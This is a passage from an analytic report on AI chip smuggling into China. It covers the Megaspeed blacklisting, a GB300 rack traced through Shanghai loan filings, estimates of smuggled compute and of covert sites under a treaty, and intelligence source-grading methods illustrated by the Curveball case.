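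NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reports that Reuters found separate support for the first half of that route in shipping records, which show that the subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. But finding no chips in a Jakarta office would mean little by itself, because Megaspeed also rents space on an industrial estate 45 kilometres away, which is a more likely place for them.

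Investigators could at least test the private-jet story. Ten thousand chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, each weighing more than a hundred kilograms. Unless smugglers took the chips out first, moving the servers by business jet would take dozens of flights, and aviation authorities keep flight records.

Megaspeed's finances show how closely it worked with Chinese customers. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, lent it money in 2024, and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Reuters later obtained internal documents that record US$13.3 billion in deals with Apex and others. The entries include a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440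 Blackwell systems.

These sums are enormous, but a lawful rental business would produce the same kind of contracts. Both entries amend an existing agreement to provide computing power from data centres outside China, so adding them together could count some of the hardware twice. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that the documents don't show who used the computing power or whether any hardware went to China. C4ADS found a complicated ownership structure in which Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. This would be a reason to look more closely at any shipment, but it doesn't show where a particular shipment ended up.

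On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them US-controlled goods, and the department will refuse applications by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users, which it can do without proving that any did. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

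The blacklisting presumably rests on the investigation that began in 2024, so an analyst who treats it as new evidence on top of the earlier findings may be counting the same facts twice. Political pressure may explain the timing of the blacklisting, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the delay ten days earlier.

Singapore's inquiry has so far produced less than the American listing might suggest. Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. They did warn her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. They are still investigating the company and six people other than Huang. The American joint statement announced no charges against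 her or Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

### A serial number in Shanghai

Four days after the blacklisting, Bloomberg reported that some of Nvidia's most powerful hardware was in a Shanghai data centre. The evidence came from loan filings, which showed that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered a GB300 NVL72 as collateral. This rack is about the size of a large fridge, weighs more than 1,500 kilograms and holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. The filings listed its serial number and its location, a large data-centre development called the Yangtze River Delta Project.

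Bloomberg's reporters looked up that serial number in a public warranty database. It belonged to a product made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia's chips into servers, and the model name matched Gigabyte's GB300 rack. This match is much better evidence than a model name in a tender, because a borrower can write any model name on a form, but an invented serial number would be unlikely to match a real rack of the right type.

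A borrower could still deceive a lender with a genuine serial number, either by copying it from a rack somewhere else or by pledging equipment and then moving it. Bloomberg's account does not mention anyone outside the project seeing the rack. But the bank had good reason to check because it had 96 million yuan at stake, so the simplest explanation is that the rack is where the borrower said it was.

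Other filings make it less likely that the rack was an isolated mistake. Shanghai Kezhan, which had received the suspicious "storage chassis", borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a lender owned by a Shanghai government agency. When it took the loan, it described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200s there, but gave no serial numbers, which makes them harder to trace. Shanghai Longjie, which has the same parent company as Shuoyao, disclosed servers with Hopper chips from Super Micro and Dell. It is unclear whether those shipments had US approval.

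Nobody has yet shown how the GB300 rack reached China. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack or when, and said that the company complies with the law. The original sale may have been legal, because many smuggled products first go to buyers in countries without restrictions. Gigabyte's sales records would identify at least the first buyer, so an investigator with the power to demand them could learn much more than a journalist.

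Nobody has shown that Megaspeed was involved either, though Bloomberg reports several connections. In 2024, Megaspeed used an artist's impression of the Shanghai project to describe its largest data centre to investors, without naming the country. Alice Huang has ties to companies that invested in the project. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". These connections are a good reason to investigate Megaspeed, but they don't show that it supplied the rack. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia hardware there, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

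A Gigabyte subsidiary also supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian business, but this adds very little evidence because Gigabyte sells servers to many customers.

The filings also can't show how much restricted hardware is at the site. Local media say it could eventually house 800,000 servers, and the plans call for more computing power per unit of electricity than Chinese chips could easily deliver. Like the permits in Xinjiang, this is evidence of intention. The hardware listed in the loan papers is a tiny fraction of what the plan would require, but the papers cover only equipment that companies pledged as collateral. A company that paid cash for a thousand racks wouldn't appear in them.

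Even so, the case weakens the common argument, once made by Jensen Huang, that these racks are too big to smuggle. If the filings are accurate, at least one rack reached Shanghai despite the US ban. If each of its chips is rated as an Nvidia B200, the rack has the capacity of about 160 H100 equivalents, ten times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored site.

### People who know what the chips are doing

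A loan contract can show that there is a rack in Shanghai, but not whether anyone is using it to train a model. The engineers who run the rack are the most likely to know. Recruitment can help identify them. For example, Shuoyao sought engineers to work on H100s and H200s at a commercial complex about half a kilometre from the data centre.

Employees can answer questions that documents seldom can, such as who ordered a training run and whether the company told them to keep it secret. But a technician may know only one room in a large building and guess at the rest. A source may also have a grudge, want money or repeat office gossip, and a government may send someone with a false story to waste investigators' time. The Indonesian official in the Megaspeed case probably had access to police findings, but his claim about the chips' final destination described what other people believed.

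Under the MIRI draft treaty, interviews and whistleblowers would help expose violations that chip tracking might miss. Interviews are most useful if inspectors can question several people separately and compare their accounts, because a group has to agree on many details to sustain a false story. They are least useful if the government running the hidden site chooses the witnesses and can punish them afterwards. Whistleblowers partly avoid this problem because they choose when to speak, but they take a greater personal risk. The treaty's promise of protection may offer little reassurance to someone whose own government is breaking the treaty.

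Money may persuade some of them. In 2025 the US senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling to BIS between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. A $50 million fine would bring an informant at least $5 million. Because the reward depends on a fine, somebody who invents a story would get nothing.

This arrangement would work best for people close to companies that the United States can punish, such as a clerk at an American server maker who notices that a customer's address is an empty office. It would offer much less to an engineer at the hidden site, because the US government may be unable to collect a fine from the engineer's employer in China, and then there would be no money to share. Rewards would also bring in more mistaken reports from people who honestly suspect a competitor or former employer,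 and BIS would need staff to check them.

A 2026 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, argues that human sources become more valuable as AI-made noise fills other channels. There is a good case for this, since language models can produce a convincing fake tender, invoice or job advertisement in seconds, and an analyst may have to read hundreds to find a genuine one. A person with known access to a site can answer follow-up questions, and the analyst can compare the answers with that person's earlier reports.

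But people read fabricated documents too, so a report isn't more reliable just because it came from a person. The broker on the industrial estate may have got his "ten thousand Nvidia cards" from a fake sales offer and repeated it in good faith. Official registers are also harder to falsify than documents in general. It is easy to make a false loan contract, but much harder to get it into a lender's filings to a Chinese regulator with a serial number that matches the right product in a Taiwanese company's database. As forgeries become easier to make, the most valuable evidence, whether from a person or a file, will be whatever an analyst can check against a record that the source doesn't control.

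For the industrial estate, the analyst can start by searching for the logistics company's name. The search might turn up loans against servers, invoices, imports with an implausible price per unit, or advertisements for engineers with experience of Nvidia hardware. The analyst can also have the contact ask the broker whether he saw the cards himself and, if so, whether he has a photograph of a label. A legible serial number could show within minutes whether the product is real and who assembled it. It would also give investigators a specific item to trace, though it wouldn't show that the other 9,999 exist.

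## How much illegal compute is probably unseen?

To judge whether the other 9,999 cards could exist, an analyst needs some estimate of how many restricted chips have reached China. If the US officials' figure of about 25,000 is right, the broker's building would hold 40% of the restricted chips in the country, which is hard to believe of one logistics company. If the true figure is nearer to Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, the building would hold about 1.5% of them, and the claim is at least possible.

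Nobody can count hidden chips directly. Researchers start from the smuggling that somebody has noticed and then guess how much nobody has.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI compiled a database of allegations made in 2024 and 2025, using indictments and investigative journalism. Its twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The smallest case involves a college student with six chips, and the two largest account for almost 90% of the H100e. In the largest, which involves about 141,000 H100e, US prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Super Micro sent US$2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British institute, adds that the accused allegedly used dummy equipment to get through audits. The second largest case is Megaspeed, whose missing chips total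 about 111,000 H100e.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Super Micro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers there, although other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total arrived. Epoch AI therefore lets the Super Micro figure vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and the Megaspeed figure between zero and 50,000 chips. It also discounts the whole database for false or exaggerated claims, with a median accuracy of 80% and a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled compute that appears in known cases:

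- Smuggled total = alleged diversions × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

The median detection rate is about 25%, so for every chip in a known case there would be three that nobody has reported.

Epoch AI's median estimate from this evidence is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of the results, so a calculation with midpoints will only roughly match. Taking the middle of the range for each of the two big, doubtful cases reduces the database from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 0.8 for accuracy gives 153,000, and dividing by 25% gives 612,000. Starting from the full 282,000 would give about 900,000, which is too high because it leaves out the doubts about those two cases.

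Only the first input is close to data, and even then the researchers sometimes had to guess the mix of chip models to convert a dollar value into a number of chips. The other three inputs are judgements. The detection rate is the weakest because the researchers based it on estimates for other crimes. Investigators are thought to detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud.

A detection rate well below 25% wouldn't be surprising for chip smuggling, because BIS has far fewer staff to look for offenders than tax offices do. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Chinese law and a US–China agreement also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. There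 is still a reasonable argument for a rate closer to 25%, because a smuggler who is caught usually leaves records of earlier shipments, so a single arrest can expose years of trade. Large schemes also leave more traces than small ones, so the share of chips detected could be higher than the share of smugglers.

The table shows what happens to the 153,000 H100e of discounted known cases at different detection rates.

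| Detection rate | Smuggled total (H100e) | Part outside known cases (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 33% | 464,000 | 311,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

The total changes by a factor of eight between the first row and the last, but the unseen part changes by a factor of 36. So the unseen part, which the analyst most wants to know, also depends most on a number taken from elsewhere.

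Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably closer to what the researchers used, since 24.5% is the midpoint of 10% and 60% on a logarithmic scale. Using 60% instead of 80% would change only the low estimates, raising the low end of the total in the table from 191,000 to 255,000.

Dividing the number of discovered chips by the detection rate can also mislead. If the rate is held at 25%, every 10,000 chips that investigators discover add 40,000 to the estimated total. But investigators may only have found a larger share of the chips already included in the estimate, in which case the detection rate should rise and the total should stay the same. Anyone updating the estimate after a big arrest has to decide how much to raise each number, and the arrest alone doesn't provide enough information to do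 that.

### Counting sellers instead

Epoch AI made a second estimate based on the vendors selling the chips inside China. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips. From such reports, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when fewer journalists published counts. It generally assumed that each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months of 2025 when the United States had cut off sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China.

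The logarithmic midpoints for 2024 are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips a year. The average is higher because a few very large vendors can sell as much as dozens of ordinary ones. The researchers then scaled the result up because they judged that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find. This gives about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

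A store that claims to sell H100s may have none, and two stores may be offering the same hardware. Grunewald and Fist faced this problem when they searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion estimate, and published a median of 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end of this interval is higher than that of either original estimate because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, averaging tends to cancel an error in one estimate with an error in the other. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, but five of the twelve cases appear in both estimates, and some servers that the Financial Times found on the Chinese market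 may be the same ones as in the Super Micro indictment. A range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million would be safer.

All of this describes the end of 2025. The stock has presumably grown since then, but authorities have broken up several large smuggling operations and the United States has loosened its rules, so the rate of growth is unknown.

### How much the other estimates add

Two earlier estimates are lower, but within the same range. Grunewald and Fist published theirs through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS simulated two routes into China: small orders through shell companies, and large orders through real cloud businesses that smugglers set up as fronts. The median was about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, started from that figure and added 312,000 H100e for 2025. (Epoch AI dates the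 article to April 2025, but it discusses the Super Micro arrests of March 2026.)

| H100e smuggled, with 90% interval | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Cumulative | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers moved. For 2024, Epoch AI thinks a larger share were H100s and H200s and fewer were the older A100s. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells, each counted as roughly 2.5 H100s. The estimates are closer on the total number of chips, before converting to H100 equivalents.

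The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is only limited reassurance. Zakaria took his 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about vendors from CNAS, and all three relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. If the reporters in 2024 met unusually boastful dealers, all three estimates are too high.

Such estimates can change quickly. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they made a serious effort, and gave a 50% chance of more than 12,500 in 2024. Less than two years later, CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was eleven times that. The Super Micro arrests alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

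Two seemingly independent estimates of China's total compute agree, but their agreement is very weak evidence about how much was smuggled. Zakaria counted the supply. Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, worked from what China's AI companies need to do, without seeing Zakaria's count. Both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. Smuggled chips are only about a sixth of Zakaria's total, so halving or doubling that part would leave the total well within his range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

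The largest part of Zakaria's total, about 1 million H100e, is compute that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Epoch AI leaves this out because its estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. The legality of past rentals is disputed, so the same spreadsheet can give either 450,000 or 1.5 million H100e as China's "illegal compute", depending on whether rentals are counted. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a rumour about a building in China.

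### What a state could hide from a treaty

Smugglers today mostly have to deceive exporters and a small enforcement office. Under a treaty, a government might try to hide chips from another government that was counting them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how successful this could be in *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI data centres.

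The central estimate in the project's supplement on covert projects is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China runs a competent diversion effort, beginning a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its own side competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives a corresponding estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips from customer records and the size of most data centres, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for.

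The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so even this small percentage range would amount to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In one comment, a member of the project put the covert effort in the story at about 500,000. A reader cited 1.5 million as the median, and an author replied that this was before allowing for the chance of detection. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. They also list the subject among those where further research could most easily improve the analysis.

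The same percentages of a world stock of about 20 million H100e, roughly what existed at the end of 2025, come to 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. Smugglers have probably already brought more than that into China. The two results are compatible because the AI Futures Project assumes much better tracking than exists now and estimates how much a state could hide without leaving clear proof, whereas smugglers have left plenty of proof.

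The public record is still far from 98.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Most of these are presumably in ordinary commercial use. Governments with access to Nvidia's sales records could trace many more of the chips, and the estimate in *Plan A* depends on them doing so.

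Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock can't grow after the agreement begins. The analyst would then be looking for a fixed amount of ageing hardware, which is much easier than today's problem.

### From chips to buildings

An estimate of 660,000 H100e doesn't say how many places they are in. At 1.5 kW per H100, the same stock could look like any row of this table:

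| H100e per site | Sites needed for 660,000 H100e | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 or 7 | 150 MW |
| 10,000 | 66 | 15 MW |
| 1,000 | 660 | 1.5 MW |
| 300 | 2,200 | 0.45 MW |

The truth is certainly a mixture of the rows, and the evidence favours the lower ones. Many sellers handle dozens of chips at a time, but a few are far bigger. Gate of the Era, a reseller in Epoch AI's evidence from the Chinese market, reportedly sold about $400 million worth, or roughly 10,000 chips at the average price Epoch AI uses for that market. That could fill the broker's building, but only if all the chips went to one buyer. Even the Super Micro servers allegedly went through a network of brokers, who could have sold them to many different buyers. Running many smuggled chips together is also harder because Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk doubts how usable they are in large clusters.

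Another reason the top row is the least likely is that a site with 100,000 H100e is hard to hide, even for a government. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site of that size is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. An underground site would be easier to maintain than an underwater one, and its construction would be easier to hide, for example by disguising it as mining. However, it may be easier to detect once it is finished.

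The second row can't be the full explanation either. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so 66 secret ones in China alone would be remarkably many. Some of the chips may be in large, publicly known data centres, next to legal hardware, as the Shanghai rack appears to be.

### A rough prior for one province

The analyst can now put a number on the chance that the province around the industrial estate has at least one site with 10,000 or more smuggled H100e. The calculation needs four inputs:

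- The smuggled stock, which is 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million).
- The share of it in sites of at least 10,000 H100e, say 20% (5% to 50%).
- The average size of those sites, say 15,000 H100e (10,000 to 20,000).
- The province's share of them, say 3% (1% to 10%). Mainland China has 31 provinces and equivalent regions, so 3% is an even split, but cheap electricity could attract far more sites to some than to others.

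Only the first has any published research behind it. The other three are guesses, and an analyst with local knowledge should replace them.

With the central values, large sites hold 132,000 H100e, which implies about nine sites in China and an expected 0.26 in the province. If the sites are scattered independently, the probability that the province has at least one is 1 − e^(−0.26), or about 23%. Setting all four inputs to their most optimistic or most pessimistic values gives a probability below 1% or above 99%, but all four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent and each range is treated as a 90% interval, the probability ranges from roughly 4% to 80%. Averaging over that whole spread gives a prior of about 30%.

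A range of 4% to 80% is wide, but it rules out dismissing the report because "nobody could have that many chips" or assuming that such a site must be nearby. The definition of a facility matters more than any of the inputs. If a site with 300 chips counted as a facility, half the stock split into lots of that size would make 1,100 sites, or about 33 in an average province, and the probability would be close to 100%.

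Under a treaty, the calculation would also need the probability that the state is cheating, because the AI Futures Project estimates only how much a state could hide if it tried. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is cheating, and that a cheating China would split 100,000 H100e among ten sites in random provinces. If China were cheating, a given province would have a 28% chance of holding at least one site, so the prior would be 0.3 × 0.28, or about 8%. The sites would also not be independent, because finding one would prove that the programme exists and make the other nine much more likely.

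The prior is still much higher for the province than for the broker's building. If the province has fifty buildings with enough space and power for ten thousand cards, dividing the 0.26 expected sites evenly among them gives each a probability of about 0.5%. Nearly all of the evidence for this building therefore has to come from the broker.

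## How is an unverified source graded, and how well does grading work?

If nearly all the evidence for the building comes from the broker, the analyst has to decide how far to trust him. NATO intelligence staffs record such a decision as a letter and a number, using the Admiralty Code, or NATO system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War.

### The letter and the number

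The letter describes the source and the number describes the claim.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

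A source is graded from A to E on how accurate their earlier reports proved. A new source gets an F, however respectable they seem. The claim gets a separate number, based on how well it fits what the analyst already knows. NATO's 2003 wording for a 1, "confirmed by other sources", was stricter than the present wording. The evaluator had to be certain that the new report and the existing information had different origins, so a 1 in an older file may reflect stronger confirmation than one given today.

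An F6 report comes from an untested source and concerns something the analyst can't compare with any known pattern, so the evaluator doesn't know whether to believe it. The worst grade is E5, even though F and 6 are at the bottom of their columns. Under the older NATO wording that Dragos reproduces, an evaluator should give a 6 only when no other rating would be accurate.

### Grading the broker

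The analyst first has to decide whose reliability to grade. The official who passed on the paragraph may deserve a B, but he can only vouch for what the journalist told him. The broker is the one who claims to know about the cards, and nobody has used him as a source before, so the grade is F.

The broker made three claims, and each needs its own number:

- Restricted chips are on the estate. Smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands into China, so this is possible, but nothing else connects them with this estate. The grade is F3.
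- There are ten thousand of them in one facility. Dealers usually sell a few hundred at a time, so this is doubtful: F4. Another analyst could defend a 3, because at least one reseller has reportedly sold about 10,000 chips.
- An AI laboratory is using them. The analyst has nothing to compare this with, so it gets F6.

A satellite picture of new chillers might raise the second claim to a 3 but shouldn't raise it to a 1, because the chillers could belong to a cold store. The broker's letter grade would stay at F until somebody had checked the broker's other claims.

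### What happens when people use the grades

NATO tells evaluators to judge the letter and the number independently, but they tend not to, according to research reviewed by Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that evaluators mostly gave matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3. Work by Miron and colleagues in 1978 suggested that evaluators use the letter as a clue to the number, but not the reverse. Some matching is reasonable, since good sources should provide true information more often, but a number derived only from the letter adds nothing to the grade.

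Readers also have trouble interpreting the grades. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they read a differently graded report about each of two camps and chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. In the other, they gave a probability for every grade. In a third of cases, a captain's two sets of answers contradicted each other or gave no clear ranking. Officers who interpret grades such as C1 and A3 inconsistently are unlikely to agree with each other about them.

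Much of the recent work comes from Daniel Irwin, David Mandel and their collaborators, including Kelly and colleagues. Kelly's group tested 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, of whom only 62% said they already knew the grading scales. The analysts saw grades with no report attached. They rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The researchers then repeated the test with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States.

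Both groups gave higher ratings when either half of the grade was better, but they did not rank mixed grades consistently. The analysts thought an E1 report, a completely credible claim from an unreliable source, was slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5 report. They showed no preference between A3 and C1, or between C5 and E3, and the public showed none for any of the three pairs. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts preferred the better source in all three pairs. So an evaluator who writes "A5" can't predict whether a colleague will rank the report above or below an E1.

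It is less clear whether mixed grades also make people inconsistent. In a 2023 study of 57 people, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported that participants repeated their own judgements more closely when the letter and number matched. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the scoring method produced this result. When they applied a different method to the 2023 data and their own, they found the smallest errors for moderately mismatched grades such as A3. They consider the question open, which seems right because the answer changes with the scoring method.

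These tests used only the codes, while an analyst at work also has the text of the report. Even so, having several people grade the same report separately would at least reveal disagreements that can't be seen in a single grade.

### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball was the main source for the American belief that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the Silberman-Robb Commission, which investigated the intelligence failure for the US president, gives a detailed history of the case.

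According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service handled Curveball and passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The German service wouldn't let the Americans question him, saying he refused to talk to them and spoke no English. One American did meet him in May 2000, to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed hungover.

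The DIA's human intelligence branch made no attempt to check Curveball. It considered itself a conduit and left validation to the analysts, who could only judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible. In their joint estimate of October 2002, the US agencies described him as a defector "deemed credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they had vetted him. In Admiralty terms, they presented a number, which rates the information, as if it were a letter, which rates the source. Curveball should still have been graded F, because even a hundred reports don't establish a track record if nobody has confirmed their important claims.

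There were several warnings about Curveball. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took. American analysts dismissed this, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. A CIA division chief later said that, over lunch that autumn, a representative of the handling service had called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator. The division chief didn't think this mattered much, because he assumed there were other sources.

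One of his officers argued at a CIA meeting in December that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated, and her view prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell then used the material in his speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told Powell about the doubts. The CIA director said nobody had made him aware of them, and his deputy remembered only a passing reference to some issues.

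The corroboration was weak. In a December 2002 memorandum, the CIA cited imagery of places Curveball had described, which showed at most that he knew the places. The CIA also said that American contractors had confirmed or replicated his design. Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, reports that the arms-control expert Milton Leitenberg concluded the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible. Three other people had each supplied one report about mobile facilities. One later withdrew his account. The DIA had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but didn't recall his report, which reappeared in the October estimate.

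After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons programme. Curveball had claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. Such records would have been hard to get while Saddam Hussein ruled. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year the secret work supposedly began there. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He couldn't explain the wall, and they concluded that he had invented his story, probably to get permanent asylum.

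### One origin, several reports

Circular reporting happens when one claim returns through several channels and analysts mistake it for several independent claims. Analysts make the same error when they count reports instead of origins. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that the reports were based on forged documents, so together they provided no more evidence of a sale than the forgeries did.

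Curveball even helped confirm his own story. When coalition forces found two suspicious trailers in 2003, he looked at photographs and identified parts similar to those he had described, but the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

An inspector's guess may have come back as a defector's testimony. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) relays Leitenberg's suggestion that the idea of mobile laboratories began with Scott Ritter, a UN weapons inspector. In 1998 Ritter told Ahmed Chalabi, of the exile group the Iraqi National Congress, that he suspected Iraq might have them. This is speculation, and the CIA found no link between Curveball and Chalabi's group. The suggestion fits better with the source whom the DIA declared a fabricator in 2002, because Chalabi's group had introduced him.

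A single claim about chips can also appear in several reports. RCR Wireless News and Tom's Hardware both covered the plan for 115,000 Nvidia chips in western China, but both stories originated with Bloomberg. Readers can tell because both credit Bloomberg, whereas the origin of a secret report is often concealed. Suppose the journalist in the broker's chain publishes an article, and a friendly government then passes on the same claim from "a well-placed contact" who has read it. The analyst would appear to have two sources, even though both reports came from the broker.

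In *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe their sources so that readers can judge quality and scope. These descriptions help only as far back as the analysts can trace the information.

### Checks that need no satellite

Grading should start with the broker's access, meaning whether he could know what he claims. If he sold the cards, he would know the model and quantity, and perhaps the delivery address, but he probably wouldn't know who was using them a year later. Company registers and invoices may show whether he deals in servers at all.

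The broker's details are useful only if he couldn't have looked them up. Before the Iraq war, some CIA officers objected that much of what Curveball said wasn't secret, and that the parts analysts could corroborate were in published literature or visible in images of places that may not have been restricted. The broker could likewise have looked up the name of the estate, the power rating of an H100 and the names of Chinese AI laboratories. The date of an unreported power failure inside the building would be much better evidence. The analyst should record when the broker mentioned each detail, since it may become public later, and the contact should ask open questions to avoid supplying the answers.

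An analyst can also grade a source by his predictions. If the broker says that another 2,000 cards will arrive in the first week of March, and shipping records show such a delivery, the analyst has good reason to trust him more. A prediction that Chinese companies will keep buying chips would be worthless as a test. Deliveries are sometimes late, so one missed date shouldn't be enough to discredit him.

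Tracing a report to its origin means asking each person in the chain who told them, when, and in what words. An official may remember "about ten thousand" where a journalist heard "up to ten thousand". If a second report contains the same misspelling of the company's name, the two probably share an origin.

The broker may also have a reason to lie, such as attracting buyers or getting a competitor into trouble. That makes his story more likely to be false, but doesn't prove it is. One CIA officer noticed that Curveball was more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement than he was afterwards. An analyst can look for the same pattern in a source who wants money or a visa.

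### Forgery with AI

Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that an informant could give a language model his colleagues' names, his organisation's structure and his own past reports, and ask it to write plausible new ones. The informant could run the model on his own computer to avoid surveillance. Convincing false photographs and documents used to require an intelligence service's help, but anyone can now make them. Mulligan says that agents "may already be" doing this, but gives no cases or numbers.

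The International Atomic Energy Agency immediately recognised the Niger documents as forgeries. They contained misspelt words, wrong titles, an out-of-date legal reference and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A forger with a language model could correct most of these mistakes in a few minutes, but the supposed contract would still be missing from Niger's own files.

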